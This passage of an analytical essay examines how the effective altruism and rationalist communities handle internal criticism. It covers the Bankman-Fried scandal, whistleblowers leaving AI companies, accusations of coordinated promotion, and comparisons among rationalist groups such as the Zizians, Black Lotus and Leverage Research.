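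Defenders point out that William MacAskill and other leaders had long told people to be honest and to respect common-sense moral limits. Dustin Moskovitz saw Sam Bankman-Fried as "a gambler repeatedly doubling down", like a trader who hides one loss by taking a bigger risk. Many other people in the movement took well-paid finance jobs so they could donate, and did not steal. Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022) also rejected some popular explanations, including earning to give and the movement's reliance on billionaires.

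The dispute about his motives probably can't be settled, because it depends on what one dishonest man was thinking in the summer of 2022. Fraudsters with no interest in moral philosophy have made the same choice. His beliefs may have influenced him, given him an excuse, or made no difference.

Effective altruists helped to start Alameda, and Bankman-Fried's donations improved his reputation. The investment firm Sequoia, which had invested in FTX, published a profile that presented ethical behaviour as the company's competitive advantage and contrasted his utilitarianism with the libertarianism common in cryptocurrency. Investors and customers mainly hoped to make money, but some would have found this praise reassuring.

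Bankman-Fried's reputation inside the movement matters more for scrutiny than his philosophy. In the interview *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, MacAskill rejects "EA exceptionalism", the assumption that effective altruists are more honest than other people. He wants good governance instead of reliance on character. The interview also covers moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to do something bad. Nobody has shown that this happened to Bankman-Fried, but even if it didn't, his generosity was a poor reason to skip the checks that a less admirable businessman would have faced.

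### Beliefs that make people speak

Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon were both willing to give up equity when they left AI companies. They spoke out in large part because they believed that AI might kill everyone.

High stakes can therefore discourage criticism from people who worry about damaging an organisation they think is saving the world, and encourage it from people who worry about protecting one they think is endangering the world. If this is right, AI companies should face more dramatic public criticism from believers than charities do, and they have. But press interest and the researchers' freedom to find other jobs could also explain this pattern.

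In *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013), the psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young found that people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour. People prompted to think about fairness were also more willing to report it than people prompted to think about loyalty. This experiment is better evidence of causation than a collection of famous whistleblowing cases, but the participants were not risking their careers, and few can have thought that a report might endanger humanity.

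Loyalty to a cause may work differently from loyalty to a colleague. Hirschman thought that loyal members could be valuable critics because they stay and try to put things right when others would leave. A researcher who is loyal to the goal of safe AI may feel bound to report a manager who ignores it. Among effective altruists, however, loyalties to the cause, to an employer and to friends often involve the same few people, so they may be hard to separate.

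Close networks can spread criticism as well as suppress it. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) reports that the researcher Parker Thayer noticed that accounts of people worried about extinction had promoted Coxon's posts within minutes. Thayer pointed out that these people and the AI companies belonged to overlapping funding networks, and suspected a public relations campaign for regulation. Elon Musk agreed, calling it a "psy op".

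Rapid promotion is weak evidence of a plot, since people tend to share messages they agree with. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the network, were also both investors in Anthropic. If the network existed to protect its funders' interests, spreading an attack on a company they partly owned worked against that purpose.

The movement has also given attention to many of its critics. Fodor's post received 452 points on the EA Forum. Cremer and Kemp's paper appeared in an academic anthology in 2024. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published the long article about the field's insularity and disclosed the connection. This record shows that the movement can tolerate criticism. But publishing criticism is much easier than acting on it, and none of these examples shows that a funder changed a grant or a board changed a decision.

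### Rationalist groups as a partial comparison

Claims that effective altruism is unusually bad at scrutiny need a comparison with other communities, which nobody has made. Fodor said he lacked the data, Cremer asked for more research, and Ahmed and colleagues studied only one community. Brennan suggests that rationalists may be no more dysfunctional than anyone else, "just more interestingly dysfunctional". They may seem worse because a murder with a complicated philosophical explanation gets far more attention than an ordinary one.

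Brennan's essay allows some comparisons within the same community, because it covers perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and not all of the groups seem to have caused harm. The worst were the Zizians, a loose group linked to six violent deaths. Brennan thinks they turned violent because they sincerely believed that people should always escalate when threatened, and disagrees with the many academics who treat a dangerous group's beliefs as excuses for what its leaders want. Brennan calls the account of the Zizians' inner workings speculative, because there were no former members to interview.

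Other groups discouraged dissent by controlling whom members talked to. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, would ask several followers for their opinions when another follower objected to his behaviour. If three said he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent the fourth to talk to the critic, who then heard only that someone else saw nothing wrong. A manager in any organisation could use this trick, but it works best on people whose friends all belong to the group.

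Yet people with much the same beliefs also formed groups that worked well. Members of Benton House, an early shared house for rationalists, thought the future of humanity might depend on them. They learned to drive, found programming jobs and helped someone immigrate. One member had been depressed and unemployed when he joined, so the house did not succeed merely by choosing people without problems.

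The groups within Leverage Research are an even closer comparison, because they shared a founder and an organisation. According to Brennan's interviewees, groups with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to function better than groups that spent ten hours at a time examining one another's minds. Brennan attributes the difference to contact with the outside world. A theory about a colleague's hidden motives is much harder to test than a computer program.

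This fits GiveWell's experience with malaria figures, which its staff could check against another source. But people at Leverage were not assigned to groups at random, and those who preferred building software may already have been more stable. A fairer test would follow young nonprofits of similar size, some inside the movement and some outside it, and record how long each board took to act after the first internal warning.
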